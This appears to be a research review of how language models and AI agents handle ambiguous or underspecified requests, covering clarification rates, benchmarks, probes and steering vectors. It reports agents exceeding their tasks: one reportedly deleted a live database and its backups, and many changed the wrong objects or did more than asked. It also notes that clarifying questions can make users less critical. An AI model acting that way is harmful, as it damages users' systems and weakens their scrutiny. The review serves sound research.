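Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detect Lisa's unreliability but fail to use it. That is plausible for GPT-5.1, but the ratings and the questions come from separate sessions, and asking a model to rate confidence after every structure could itself make it track who is reliable. The models' comments at the end of the rating sessions also suggest that they misunderstood the difference. They correctly said that Pia was easier to follow, but also said that Lisa left out information more often, when the two did so equally often. A model that believes this has no reason to treat Pia's omissions as safer than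 Lisa's.

People did adjust to the speaker, though the comparison is loose. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half the participants asked at least one question, even though nobody answered. They asked questions on 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's.

### The explanation from training rewards

Annotators compare possible replies, and developers commonly train chatbots on this preference data to produce the kind of reply annotators prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this training discourages clarifying questions because annotators usually judge only the next reply. Suppose one reply to the All-Star question names the basketball player and another asks which league. An annotator who was thinking of basketball sees that only the first reply answers the question, and doesn't see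 how asking would help someone who follows hockey.

If this is right, training has raised the model's threshold for asking, and the ambiguity signal is outweighed.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, for replies that contain a question. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. But they counted every kind of question, including polite offers of more help, and the dataset is synthetic, so the comparison shows little about what human annotators prefer.

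They also trained Mistral 7B on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional support conversations. The longer it trained, the less its clarifying questions matched the places where human supporters had asked them (a correlation of −0.78). The clarification rate was 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error, so the result doesn't show that preference training makes models ask less, though it is often taken to mean that. The rate of follow-up questions did fall, from 20% to 16%. Llama models trained on human preferences showed a clearer decline of 7 to 12% on average, but that average combines clarifying questions with follow-ups and acknowledgements.

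*Abstain-R1* shows more directly that rewards can change how often a model withholds an answer. When training did not penalize abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained far more, including on questions it should have answered. It also became better at refusing and clarifying when a question was unanswerable. The paper does not establish that the rewards used for commercial chatbots made them more likely to answer.

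People don't necessarily dislike clarifying questions, either. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The half who first answered two clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied than those who got a recommendation straight away. This fits the idea that the problem is the timing of annotators' ratings, since these participants had seen the final recommendation. But the questions were about personal preferences, and people may be less patient with a chatbot that asks which league they meant.

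Training a model on satisfaction ratings given at the end of a conversation could teach it to ask clarifying questions because they make users less critical, whether or not the answers improve its recommendations. The participants who answered questions spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a recommendation broke one of their stated requirements. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

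### The explanation from the judging prompt

A rival explanation is that the judging prompt itself causes the models to recognize ambiguity. Su and Cardie told the models that an ambiguous question may have several interpretations, lack context, or refer to different entities or times. Nearly any search question meets one of these conditions if read closely enough. If so, a model that answers the MVP question directly isn't leaving out an ambiguity it had already recognized.

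The high false-alarm rates and the reasons models gave both fit this explanation. Su and Cardie sorted the models' reasons for correct judgements by type and compared them with human ones. The models cited different entities with the same name more often than humans did, and cited missing scope, such as whether a question is about a whole war or a single battle, less often. The prompt explicitly mentions different entities but not scope. So even when a model gives the right label, it may not have found the ambiguity the annotators had in mind.

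Lee and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can matter a lot. With a simple question-answering prompt, Llama 2 7B scored an F1 of 3% on ambiguous questions and 60% on clear ones. Adding instructions about ambiguity raised its score on ambiguous questions to 50% but cut its score on clear ones to 0%, because it called every clear question ambiguous. The same change raised Qwen2.5 14B's score on ambiguous questions from 4% to 45% and left its score on clear ones at 69%. The instructions brought out some ability in Qwen to tell the two kinds of question apart, whereas they only biased Llama toward calling questions ambiguous.

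*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found both effects in a single model on a different task, detecting errors in written reasoning. When the prompt listed types of error, the model caught 48 percentage points more of the omissions than with a generic prompt, with no more false alarms. When the prompt specifically told it to look for omissions, it caught another 11 points more, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%. Su and Cardie's prompt resembles the omission prompt because it names a single problem to look for.

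A prompt can also inflate how often a model asks for clarification. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model received AmbigQA questions and a list of possible actions, including asking for clarification. It asked too often, but it still answered clear questions directly more often than ambiguous ones. So the near-zero clarification rates may depend on the answering prompt as much as the recognition rates depend on the judging prompt.

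Both explanations could be true, because a prompt could inflate a weak existing ability while training discourages the model from using it. To separate them, researchers could include the same definition of ambiguity in the prompts for both tasks and compare each model's judgements and replies question by question. If the definition alone made models ask for clarification on the questions they judge ambiguous, the original gap would be due more to the prompt than to a preference for answering. If they still answered nearly everything, the reward explanation would be much more plausible.

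## How AI agents behave when a task is underspecified

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a command, software carries it out, and the model receives the result before proposing its next action. Because an agent can gather information this way, it is often right for it to act without asking a clarifying question. For example, if a request doesn't specify which file the user means, the agent can list the folder and look. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* distinguishes missing information that an agent can find by searching further from information that only the user can provide.

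A wrong guess can also do more harm. Later steps build on it, and a premature action may be irreversible, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

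But questions are also more disruptive when an agent asks them. The user has usually turned to other work, and the agent may sit idle until they reply. People may also stop reading its requests if it interrupts them too often. Ji and colleagues note that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests for permission. The value-of-information rule still applies to agents, but asking and guessing both have greater downsides.

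### Which gaps matter

*LHAW* runs agents on requests with details deleted to test whether each deletion affects the results. The researchers took tasks from three existing collections, covering office work, coding and the use of online tools, and had a language model delete one or two details from each. For example, one task asked for sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet, and the altered version asked only for a change of background colour. A deletion is "outcome-critical" if every trial fails without the detail, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if agents reliably work out what was missing. The researchers discarded requests that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete request even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

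Agents attempted the final 285 task variants and could question a simulated user who knew the original request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of the 100 online-tool variants without the user and 71% with the user's help, where a variant counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. It asked 186 questions in total, for an average gain of 0.17 percentage points per question (32 / 186). GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, for an average of 0.07 points per question.

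A model can have a high gain per question and still miss many opportunities to ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain in the study, 0.24, on office tasks, but the user's help raised its success rate there by only 4.8 points. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 benefited from asking often. It asked in 81% of trials, and its success rate on outcome-critical variants rose from 0% to 71%. Sonnet asked in 11% of trials, and its success rate rose from 45% to 48%.

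Agents also changed how many questions they asked depending on how the prompt described the user. On the online-tool variants, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer and 124 when it described a busy executive. With about half as many questions, it lost only about a third of the benefit of asking, measured by partial credit. This suggests that Sonnet was somewhat able to prioritize the questions that mattered most.

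These results don't show what agents notice by themselves, because the system prompt included a hint that the task might be missing critical information. After such a hint, a question is evidence that the agent noticed the gap only if it is about the missing information. An automated judge found targeting errors, such as failing to ask about a critical detail, in 35 to 47% of the trials in which agents asked anything. There is some evidence that agents ask selectively. On office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials with an outcome-critical gap and 58% of trials with a benign one. But *LHAW* doesn't report how often agents asked questions on the original, complete tasks, so we don't know their false-alarm rate.

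### Asking without a hint

The example requests printed in *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contain no such hint, and the agents asked far less often. Each of the 48 tasks has seven versions: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one complete task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the agent has to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and when the goal is missing, it gets the file's name but no instruction about what to do with it.

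The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They ran each one in four different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and carries out its actions. With three runs of everything, this came to 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task without breaking any of the original constraints. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version and much less often with the others:

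| What was unclear | Completed | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked for clarification more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. In *LHAW*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the variants of office tasks in which a detail was deleted, but only 19% when a vague phrase such as "a specific shade of blue" replaced the detail. *LHAW* suggests that vague phrases encourage confident guesses, while missing details are easier to spot.

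The row for missing constraints is a poor test of whether agents notice missing information, although its results look alarming. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent to open protected material, and a tool's description warns that its "validation packet" exposes credentials. The version without the constraint drops both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, and nothing in the request suggests that a rule is missing.

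The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked questions, mostly because of one called NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, so its low rate in OpenClaw doesn't mean that it can't detect gaps. Some of the questions in NullClaw probably reflect a general readiness to ask, since the rate on complete tasks was also about 6 percentage points above the average of the other harnesses.

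Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They assumed that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did on the complete task. On this assumption, the success rate on tasks with missing goals would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but the rate on tasks with missing constraints would reach only 3.2% because so few agents asked.

AM-Bench shows that agents' behaviour responds to some gaps in the task description, especially missing goals. The benchmark counts only questions addressed to the user, so it can't show whether an agent that didn't ask had noticed the gap. Stopping early can't substitute for this measure, because in a subset of runs with missing goals, GLM-5.3 left 112 tasks unfinished without breaking a constraint but asked for clarification in only 55 of them.

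Ji and colleagues also measured what agents did. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, and ran them in Claude Code and two other coding agents. In 56 to 68% of the runs where agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because of unclear references such as "the old one". They were almost as likely to act when the wording placed the action on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be much harder to undo.

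### Stating an assumption

An agent can also reveal that it has noticed a gap by stating an assumption and carrying on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* counts these replies separately. The researchers collected 176 pairs of queries in which a scientist had asked a research agent something, found the answer unsatisfactory, and added detail. The first attempts typically lacked scope (such as a time or place), precise terminology, or preferences about the answer. The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from existing benchmark questions, without telling the agents that anything might be missing. These are the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds removed:

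| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores on the original questions' marking criteria fell by 60 to 65%. The agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a user might not realise that the report answers a different question. The agents also used more search terms that came from neither the query nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they were filling in missing details from what they had learned in training.

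The "no recognition" figures probably overstate how much the agents missed. One original question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Removing the mention of tonsillectomy left a broader question about controlling bleeding, and the agent wrote about bleeding in the lungs. Its score halved, but the shortened question makes sense by itself, and a human expert might not have asked for more detail either. *LHAW* tries to screen out such cases, but the deep-research study doesn't report a similar check.

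Stating an assumption is better evidence that an agent noticed the query was incomplete, particularly if the agent names the missing detail. But some agents may state assumptions out of habit, and the study doesn't report how often they did so for complete queries. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its answers on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, so the rate depends on the style of question.

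In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no recognition of the gap in the task. The researchers suggest that agents may recognise only the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing, so this result doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 moments from partway through tasks in a text-based household game (ALFWorld), a simulated science lab (ScienceWorld) and a mock online shop (WebShop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of earlier actions. They prompted the agent to write out its thinking, then either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81% of its responses in the household game, 37% in the lab and 95% in the shop.

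The model was much more likely to act when the next step looked obvious, such as putting down an object it had carried to a shelf. In the household game, it acted in 99.7% of responses at such moments, but in only 29% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. This could mean that an obvious next step outweighs a signal that the task is missing, or that the model has no such signal and asks only when it can't generate a plausible action.

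The agents' written reasoning helps to separate these possibilities. In 920 of the 960 cases where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in the shop, it acknowledged that it didn't know what the user wanted. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey curtains. It wrote that the goal was not stated, reasoned that it must have chosen grey for a reason, and bought them without checking with the user. The guess may well have been right, because the earlier clicks came from a run in which the agent knew the task.

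In these cases, the model had already written that the goal was missing before it chose an action, so a missing signal can't explain why it didn't ask for clarification. Either the model didn't use this information or other factors outweighed it.

The researchers also ran whole tasks with incomplete or contradictory descriptions and let the agents ask for what was missing. In the household game, they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". In the lab, they removed details such as which box to use for which result, and in the shop, they added contradictory requirements. Across five models, the agents asked no questions in 82% of 2,250 episodes.

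That figure includes many cases where the agent didn't need to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question in the household game, but a partial description such as "kettle shelf" was apparently enough for it to succeed in 90% of episodes, compared with 95% when it had the full description.

The lab results are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84% with the full description to 52% with the damaged one. In 62 of the 150 episodes, it succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one. This happened in 59 of the 118 episodes where it asked no question, and in 3 of the 32 where it asked one. In some of the failures, the agent chose a different box from the one it had used with the full description, without asking for the missing rule. It often failed to ask when asking would probably have helped, but these results don't show whether it noticed that the rule was missing.

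GPT-5.6 Sol is also the most recent OpenAI model that any of these studies tested. Huang and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra to polish their paper but did not test it.

### Why written reasoning is only partial evidence

A model's written reasoning can't replace a measurement of its hidden states because, like the judging prompt in Su and Cardie's experiments, it adds text that the model then processes. If a model writes that the goal is missing, it may have represented this when it read the task, or only worked it out while writing. A probe on the hidden states before the first word of reasoning could help distinguish these cases.

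Responses that don't mention the missing task are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged it in under 3% of the responses in which it acted, compared with over 90% for DeepSeek. But Sol's visible reasoning had a median length of only 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek, so Sol may have detected the gap without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues caution that their labels don't measure private awareness.

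A model can also restate its task correctly and then act against it. After training on examples that restated the task before each action, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote in one test that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

This may be a side effect of training on recorded demonstrations. If the record shows an agent walking to a shelf with a book, a model can often predict the next action without reading the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on such records and measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. As training went on, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose. They also replaced the tasks with new ones that made the recorded action wrong. In the household game, Llama 3.1 8B chose the recorded action in 43% of its responses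 after training, up from 3% before.

Adding a penalty that kept the models sensitive to the task partly reversed this and raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. These results suggest how training could leave a signal unused. But the attention measurements come from fully specified tasks, so they don't show whether a model represents that something is missing.

### Probing agents' hidden states

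No published study appears to probe an agent's hidden states for missing task information during a long task. Kaide's thesis on block-building instructions comes closest, but it covers a single plan at a time.

Several 2026 papers probe for related properties. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained probes to predict whether a request needs a tool, such as a search engine, from the hidden state just before the model replies. The probes' AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. It stayed above 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B even when an instruction to reason first cut that model's score on tool calling from 79.5% to 31.2%. *Structured but Silent* found that probes on four families of open models were better at identifying which outside capabilities a request needs than the models were when asked. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found that hidden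 states also predict whether a model is about to call a tool.

Two other papers look at the agent's actions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) probes for whether the next action needs a tool and how risky that action is. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes for whether a tool call the model just wrote is correct.

These results make it more plausible that agents have an unused signal about missing information, but they don't demonstrate one. A task can require a tool without requiring more information from the user, and the reverse is also true. "What is the weather in Paris today?" requires a tool but is fully specified, while "Write a toast for my sister" requires no tool but omits nearly all the relevant details. Similarly, an agent can make an incorrect tool call because of a formatting mistake, even when the task is clear.

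For a direct test, researchers could start by training a probe on *LHAW*'s variants to distinguish outcome-critical deletions from benign ones. If the two kinds of deletion were similar in length, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a request is shorter than usual. Qwen3-8B would suit this test because its weights are public and Liu and colleagues have already shown that it acts without a task. Probing it before every action would show whether the ambiguity signal fades as obvious next steps appear or persists while the agent keeps acting.

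## Experiments that change the hidden states directly

Steering is a stronger test than a probe because it can show that changing the hidden states changes what the model writes. But the model may not normally rely on the vector that researchers add, so a successful steering experiment is only weak evidence about how the model works without intervention.

### Why a vector that works may not be the model's own signal

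*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. In a simple version, h₁ and h₃ each hold a copy of the input, h₂ is always 0, and

output = 2h₂ + h₃

An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only h₃ affects the output in these runs. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the part of the hidden state along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the same part from the run on 5. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The intervention worked by switching on h₂, which the network never otherwise uses, but the result can make it look as if the network stores its input along that direction.

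The added vector (2, 2, 0) is shorter than the natural difference between the two hidden states, so keeping a change small doesn't rule this out. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about interventions that researchers train to have an effect.

Results may also be misleading when the added vector is very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. Adding a vector built from correct examples restored much of the right behaviour. In Llama, this had 82% of the effect of replacing the final token's hidden states with those from a correct prompt, at the layer where the vector was added and every later one. In Qwen, on a different task, it had 54%. But the vectors were 26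 and 77 times as long as the natural difference in hidden states between the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that natural length, they had less than 2% of the effect. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same large size, including one for another task, worked at least as well as the right one.

In the same study, copying in the correct hidden state at one layer did almost nothing, but copying it in at all the later layers as well made the models answer correctly every time. So if steering at a single layer fails, the model may still use the information elsewhere.

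Shih and colleagues also found a case where a model clearly used the value they changed. They trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Then they altered the internal value of a written state without altering the text. In 80 to 91% of cases, depending on the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value, compared with about 2% for random changes. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A comparable test for ambiguity would check whether one vector makes a model ask "Which league?" about the All-Star game and "The country or the state?" about the capital of Georgia. If the model gives the same vague refusal for both, the vector is probably just pushing it towards refusing.

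### Making models decline by changing one to three neurons

Zhang and colleagues steered three models on ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly, 500 from each dataset, so the abstention rate started at 0%. They changed either the one to three positions that their small probes used, the 100 positions with the largest probe weights, or the whole hidden state. These are the resulting abstention rates:

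| Model | Dataset | 1–3 positions | 100 positions | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 52.0% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 18.0% | 38.4% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 13.2% | 28.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 50.4% | 74.0% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | SituatedQA | 23.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 7B | SituatedQA | 11.6% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

Changing three numbers out of 4,096 makes Llama withhold half of its answers. The effect is striking, but it is far from clear that those numbers have anything to do with ambiguity.

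The vector mixes ambiguity with declining, because it contrasts 100 ambiguous questions that the model had declined with 100 clear ones. Comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined with ambiguous ones it answered would have isolated declining, and comparing ambiguous and clear questions, all of which it answered, would have isolated ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues also added a suffix to each prompt to reinforce the intended style of response, so the vector could also reflect the suffix.

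Models also decline for different reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on abstention by whether the reason lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. The steered replies that Zhang and colleagues print include reasons of the first two kinds. Asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information. Llama said that it couldn't search for a video on YouTube. Only Mistral came close to noticing an ambiguity, when asked who has won the most men's world cups. It said that the answer depends on the context. None of the three asked a clarifying question. GPT-4.1, which labelled the replies, was explicitly instructed to accept a lack of real-time information as a good reason to abstain.

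The vector may also reflect question length. To construct it, the researchers pooled the averaged hidden states of both groups and took the direction of greatest variation. In Mistral, the average at position 2070 probably varies a lot with the number of tokens, because of the massive activation there.

A control that changed randomly chosen neurons by the same amount would help, but neither the paper nor its appendices include one. This control matters more than usual here because the model had answered all the test questions, so any disturbance that disrupted its replies could only raise the abstention rate. Changing position 2070 might well be such a disturbance, since Mistral depends on the constant stored there. The paper also doesn't give the value of α, so we can't compare the size of the change with natural differences between questions.

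The researchers also steered in the opposite direction on ambiguous questions that the models had declined. On AmbigQA, Llama then answered 56% of these questions directly, Mistral 20% and Gemma 18%. So the steering doesn't make models refuse just by damaging them, but we would expect the same results from a vector for declining that has nothing to do with ambiguity.

The most informative missing experiment is steering on clear questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't needed, because a probe would decide which questions to steer. That may be reasonable for a product, but it doesn't establish whether the vector's effect is specific to ambiguity. If the vector made Llama decline the MVP question just as often when the question specified the NBA, the vector would be increasing abstention in general.

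### Steering models to ask about pictures

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, tested clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters that take both images and text, and asked questions such as "What is the man holding?" about pictures that might show several men. They built vectors from pairs of replies to the same picture and question. In each pair, one reply picked a single man, and the other either asked which man the user meant or, in a second task, gave an answer for each man. Because both replies were to the same question, each vector represents asking or listing as opposed to picking, rather than the question's length or ambiguity.

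By default, the models almost never asked for clarification. With steering alone, all three asked for it on fewer than 20% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on only 3%. When the prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification if a question was ambiguous, Qwen3-VL did so on 44%. Combining the instruction with the steering vector raised this to 92%.

Across the three models and both tasks, combining the instruction with the vector produced asking or listing for 86% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66% of clear ones. For Qwen3-VL's clarifying questions, Riedler and colleagues report the share of inputs handled correctly, which means asking about ambiguous questions and not about clear ones. Adding the vector made the model ask much more often, but lowered this share from 63% with the instruction alone to 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

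The study has no comparison with random vectors, so other vectors of the same size might also have made the models ask more. Still, its results are a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' table, which would show equally good results if steering had made the models decline everything.

### Whether a person wants praise or criticism

The most thorough steering study here, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), is about a speaker's intent rather than ambiguity. It examines messages in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or an evaluation. The model has to work out what the person wants, as it would with an ambiguous request, but these messages give enough clues that a clarifying question is never the right response.

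Both kinds of message ended with identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before them set the intent, as in "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Kwon wrote eight phrasings for each intent, used them with 60 objects, and trained probes on the hidden state just before the model's reply. These probes read one token at the end of an identical passage, so they avoid the averaging that makes Zhang and colleagues' probes hard to interpret.

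Kwon also held out phrasings, training each probe on seven pairs and testing it on the eighth. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A bag-of-words classifier scored 48% on the same test, and probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61%. The probe also reached 100% in five other models from four families. This is much better evidence of a representation than any we have for ambiguous search questions. The bag-of-words baseline is easy to beat, though, because it can't learn that "be blunt" and an unfamiliar request for criticism mean similar things. A small sentence-embedding model would have been a tougher comparison.

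In a harder version, the messages only implied the intent. Someone might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it is going in their portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. Probes scored 87 to 95% across the six models, against 65% for bag-of-words. Some of this accuracy might come from tone, since messages about a birthday are warmer than messages about a portfolio. When Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5 3B but only 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. So the models probably represent implied intent, but less cleanly than the 87 to 95% scores suggest.

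### Getting models to hold back their advice

By default, some of the models offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. Kwon counted a reply as honouring the intent if it offered no feedback, and then steered each model towards recognition:

| Model | Layer steered | Honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30 of 36 | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 of 28 | 60% | 95% |
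| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41 of 48 | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 22 of 32 | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 of 32 | 93% | 96% |

The improvement is clear in the top three models and within the margin of error in the others, which had little room to improve. The scoring relied on a list of feedback phrases, but three people also labelled a sample of Qwen2.5 3B's replies without knowing which were steered, and they found about the same rise, from 71% to 100%.

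When people asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models gave feedback 77% and 80% of the time, and Llama gave it 68% of the time. When people wanted recognition, the same models gave feedback in roughly 35 to 43% of replies. This suggests that the intent already had a large effect on their replies, though they offered feedback too readily. Kwon describes the problem more strongly, calling the intent "discarded" in the top three models, meaning that their default replies don't act on it.

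Steering took more trial and error than the table shows. Kwon first tried the obvious vector, the difference between the average hidden states for the two intents at the layer where the probe did best. It didn't work and tended to increase unwanted feedback. Kwon then switched to the probe's weights and searched for a better layer. Because this search could have produced a lucky result, Kwon repeated it for Qwen2.5 3B and Llama with half of the objects held out. The effect held up in both, rising from 70% to 100% and from 53% to 87%. Kwon didn't run this check on the other four models.

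The added vector was also very large. At full strength, it was as long as the model's average hidden state at that layer. Half strength raised Qwen2.5 3B from 65% to 82%, while one and a half times full strength made its replies incoherent.

### Where in the network steering works

Kwon compared probing and steering layer by layer in two of the models. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the rate at 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon reads this as a delay between representing the intent and acting on it. The pattern is weaker in Llama, where steering at layer 10, near where the probe peaked, already raised the rate from 57% to 77%.

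This kind of delay may have little to do with models neglecting information. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the best steering vectors often come from states where a model is about to produce the target behaviour. A late-layer vector might therefore represent the model's upcoming congratulations more than the person's wish for them. Kwon acknowledges that the same delay might appear for information that models do act on, but didn't test this.

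*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) selects the direction that most increases the chance that the model will write "unanswerable". The direction may be useful for detecting unanswerable questions, but because it was chosen for this effect on the output, the effect is not evidence that the model normally uses it.

### Comparisons with random vectors

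To check that the particular vector mattered, Kwon steered 24 messages towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many replies offered feedback each time:

S = replies with feedback (towards evaluation) − replies with feedback (towards recognition)

For Qwen2.5 3B, the counts were 17 and 3, so S was 14. For Qwen2.5 7B, S was 16. The best of 48 random vectors of the same length reached 13 in the 3B model and 15 in the 7B model, so one different reply would have produced a tie in either. Most random vectors had much smaller effects, so the learned vector is unusual, but a large change in an arbitrary direction can evidently alter this behaviour a lot.

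The result also depends on the length of the reply. Those replies were limited to 45 tokens. At 100 tokens, S fell to 4 in Qwen2.5 3B, below the best random vector's 12, because the model congratulated the person and then went back to giving advice. In Llama, S tied with the random vectors at 45 tokens but beat them 7 to 3 at 100. S had a large effect at both lengths only in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect in that model was just as big after Kwon removed the first sentence of each reply, so steering did more than add "Congratulations!" to the start.

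Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. The share of replies to these requests that gave feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the vector still represents intent, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. That isn't decisive, since two very different vectors can have the same effect on the output. The fall in requested criticism isn't decisive either, since we would expect it whether the vector represented "this person wants recognition" or just "don't give feedback". One way to tell would be to steer the model and then ask it what the person wanted. If the vector changes the represented intent, the answer should change too.

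Kwon tried two other kinds of intent. For people who wanted either to vent or to get solutions, steering raised Qwen2.5 3B from 70% to 98%, while Llama already did well by default. For people who wanted either support or practical help, probes scored 71 to 86%, compared with 57% for bag-of-words, but steering failed. The learned vector gave an S of 6 in Qwen2.5 3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini, below the 19 and 16 that the best random vectors gave. Kwon also tried to explain why some models act on intent and others don't by measuring the angle between the intent direction and the output, but the result was inconclusive. The steering result is solid for one or two kinds of intent in a few small models, and we shouldn't assume that it extends to ambiguity.

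### Steering compared with telling the model

Prompting did almost as well as steering. Kwon compared several conditions in Qwen2.5 3B, using the 60 messages that wanted recognition:

| Condition | Intent honoured |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 65% |
| Vague instruction | 45% |
| Explicit instruction about the intent | 93% |
| Steering | 98% |
| Explicit instruction and steering | 100% |

The vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" seems to have made the model try harder to be helpful by giving more advice. With 60 messages, the drop from 65% to 45% could partly be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. Telling a model to think about the user may not be enough to make it act on what it represents.

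The explicit instruction worked, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of steering. But none of the 60 messages called for feedback, so a model that never gave any would have scored 100%. The comparison shows that both methods can stop the model from giving feedback, but it doesn't show that either makes the model better at judging who wants it.

### Signals that steering barely moves

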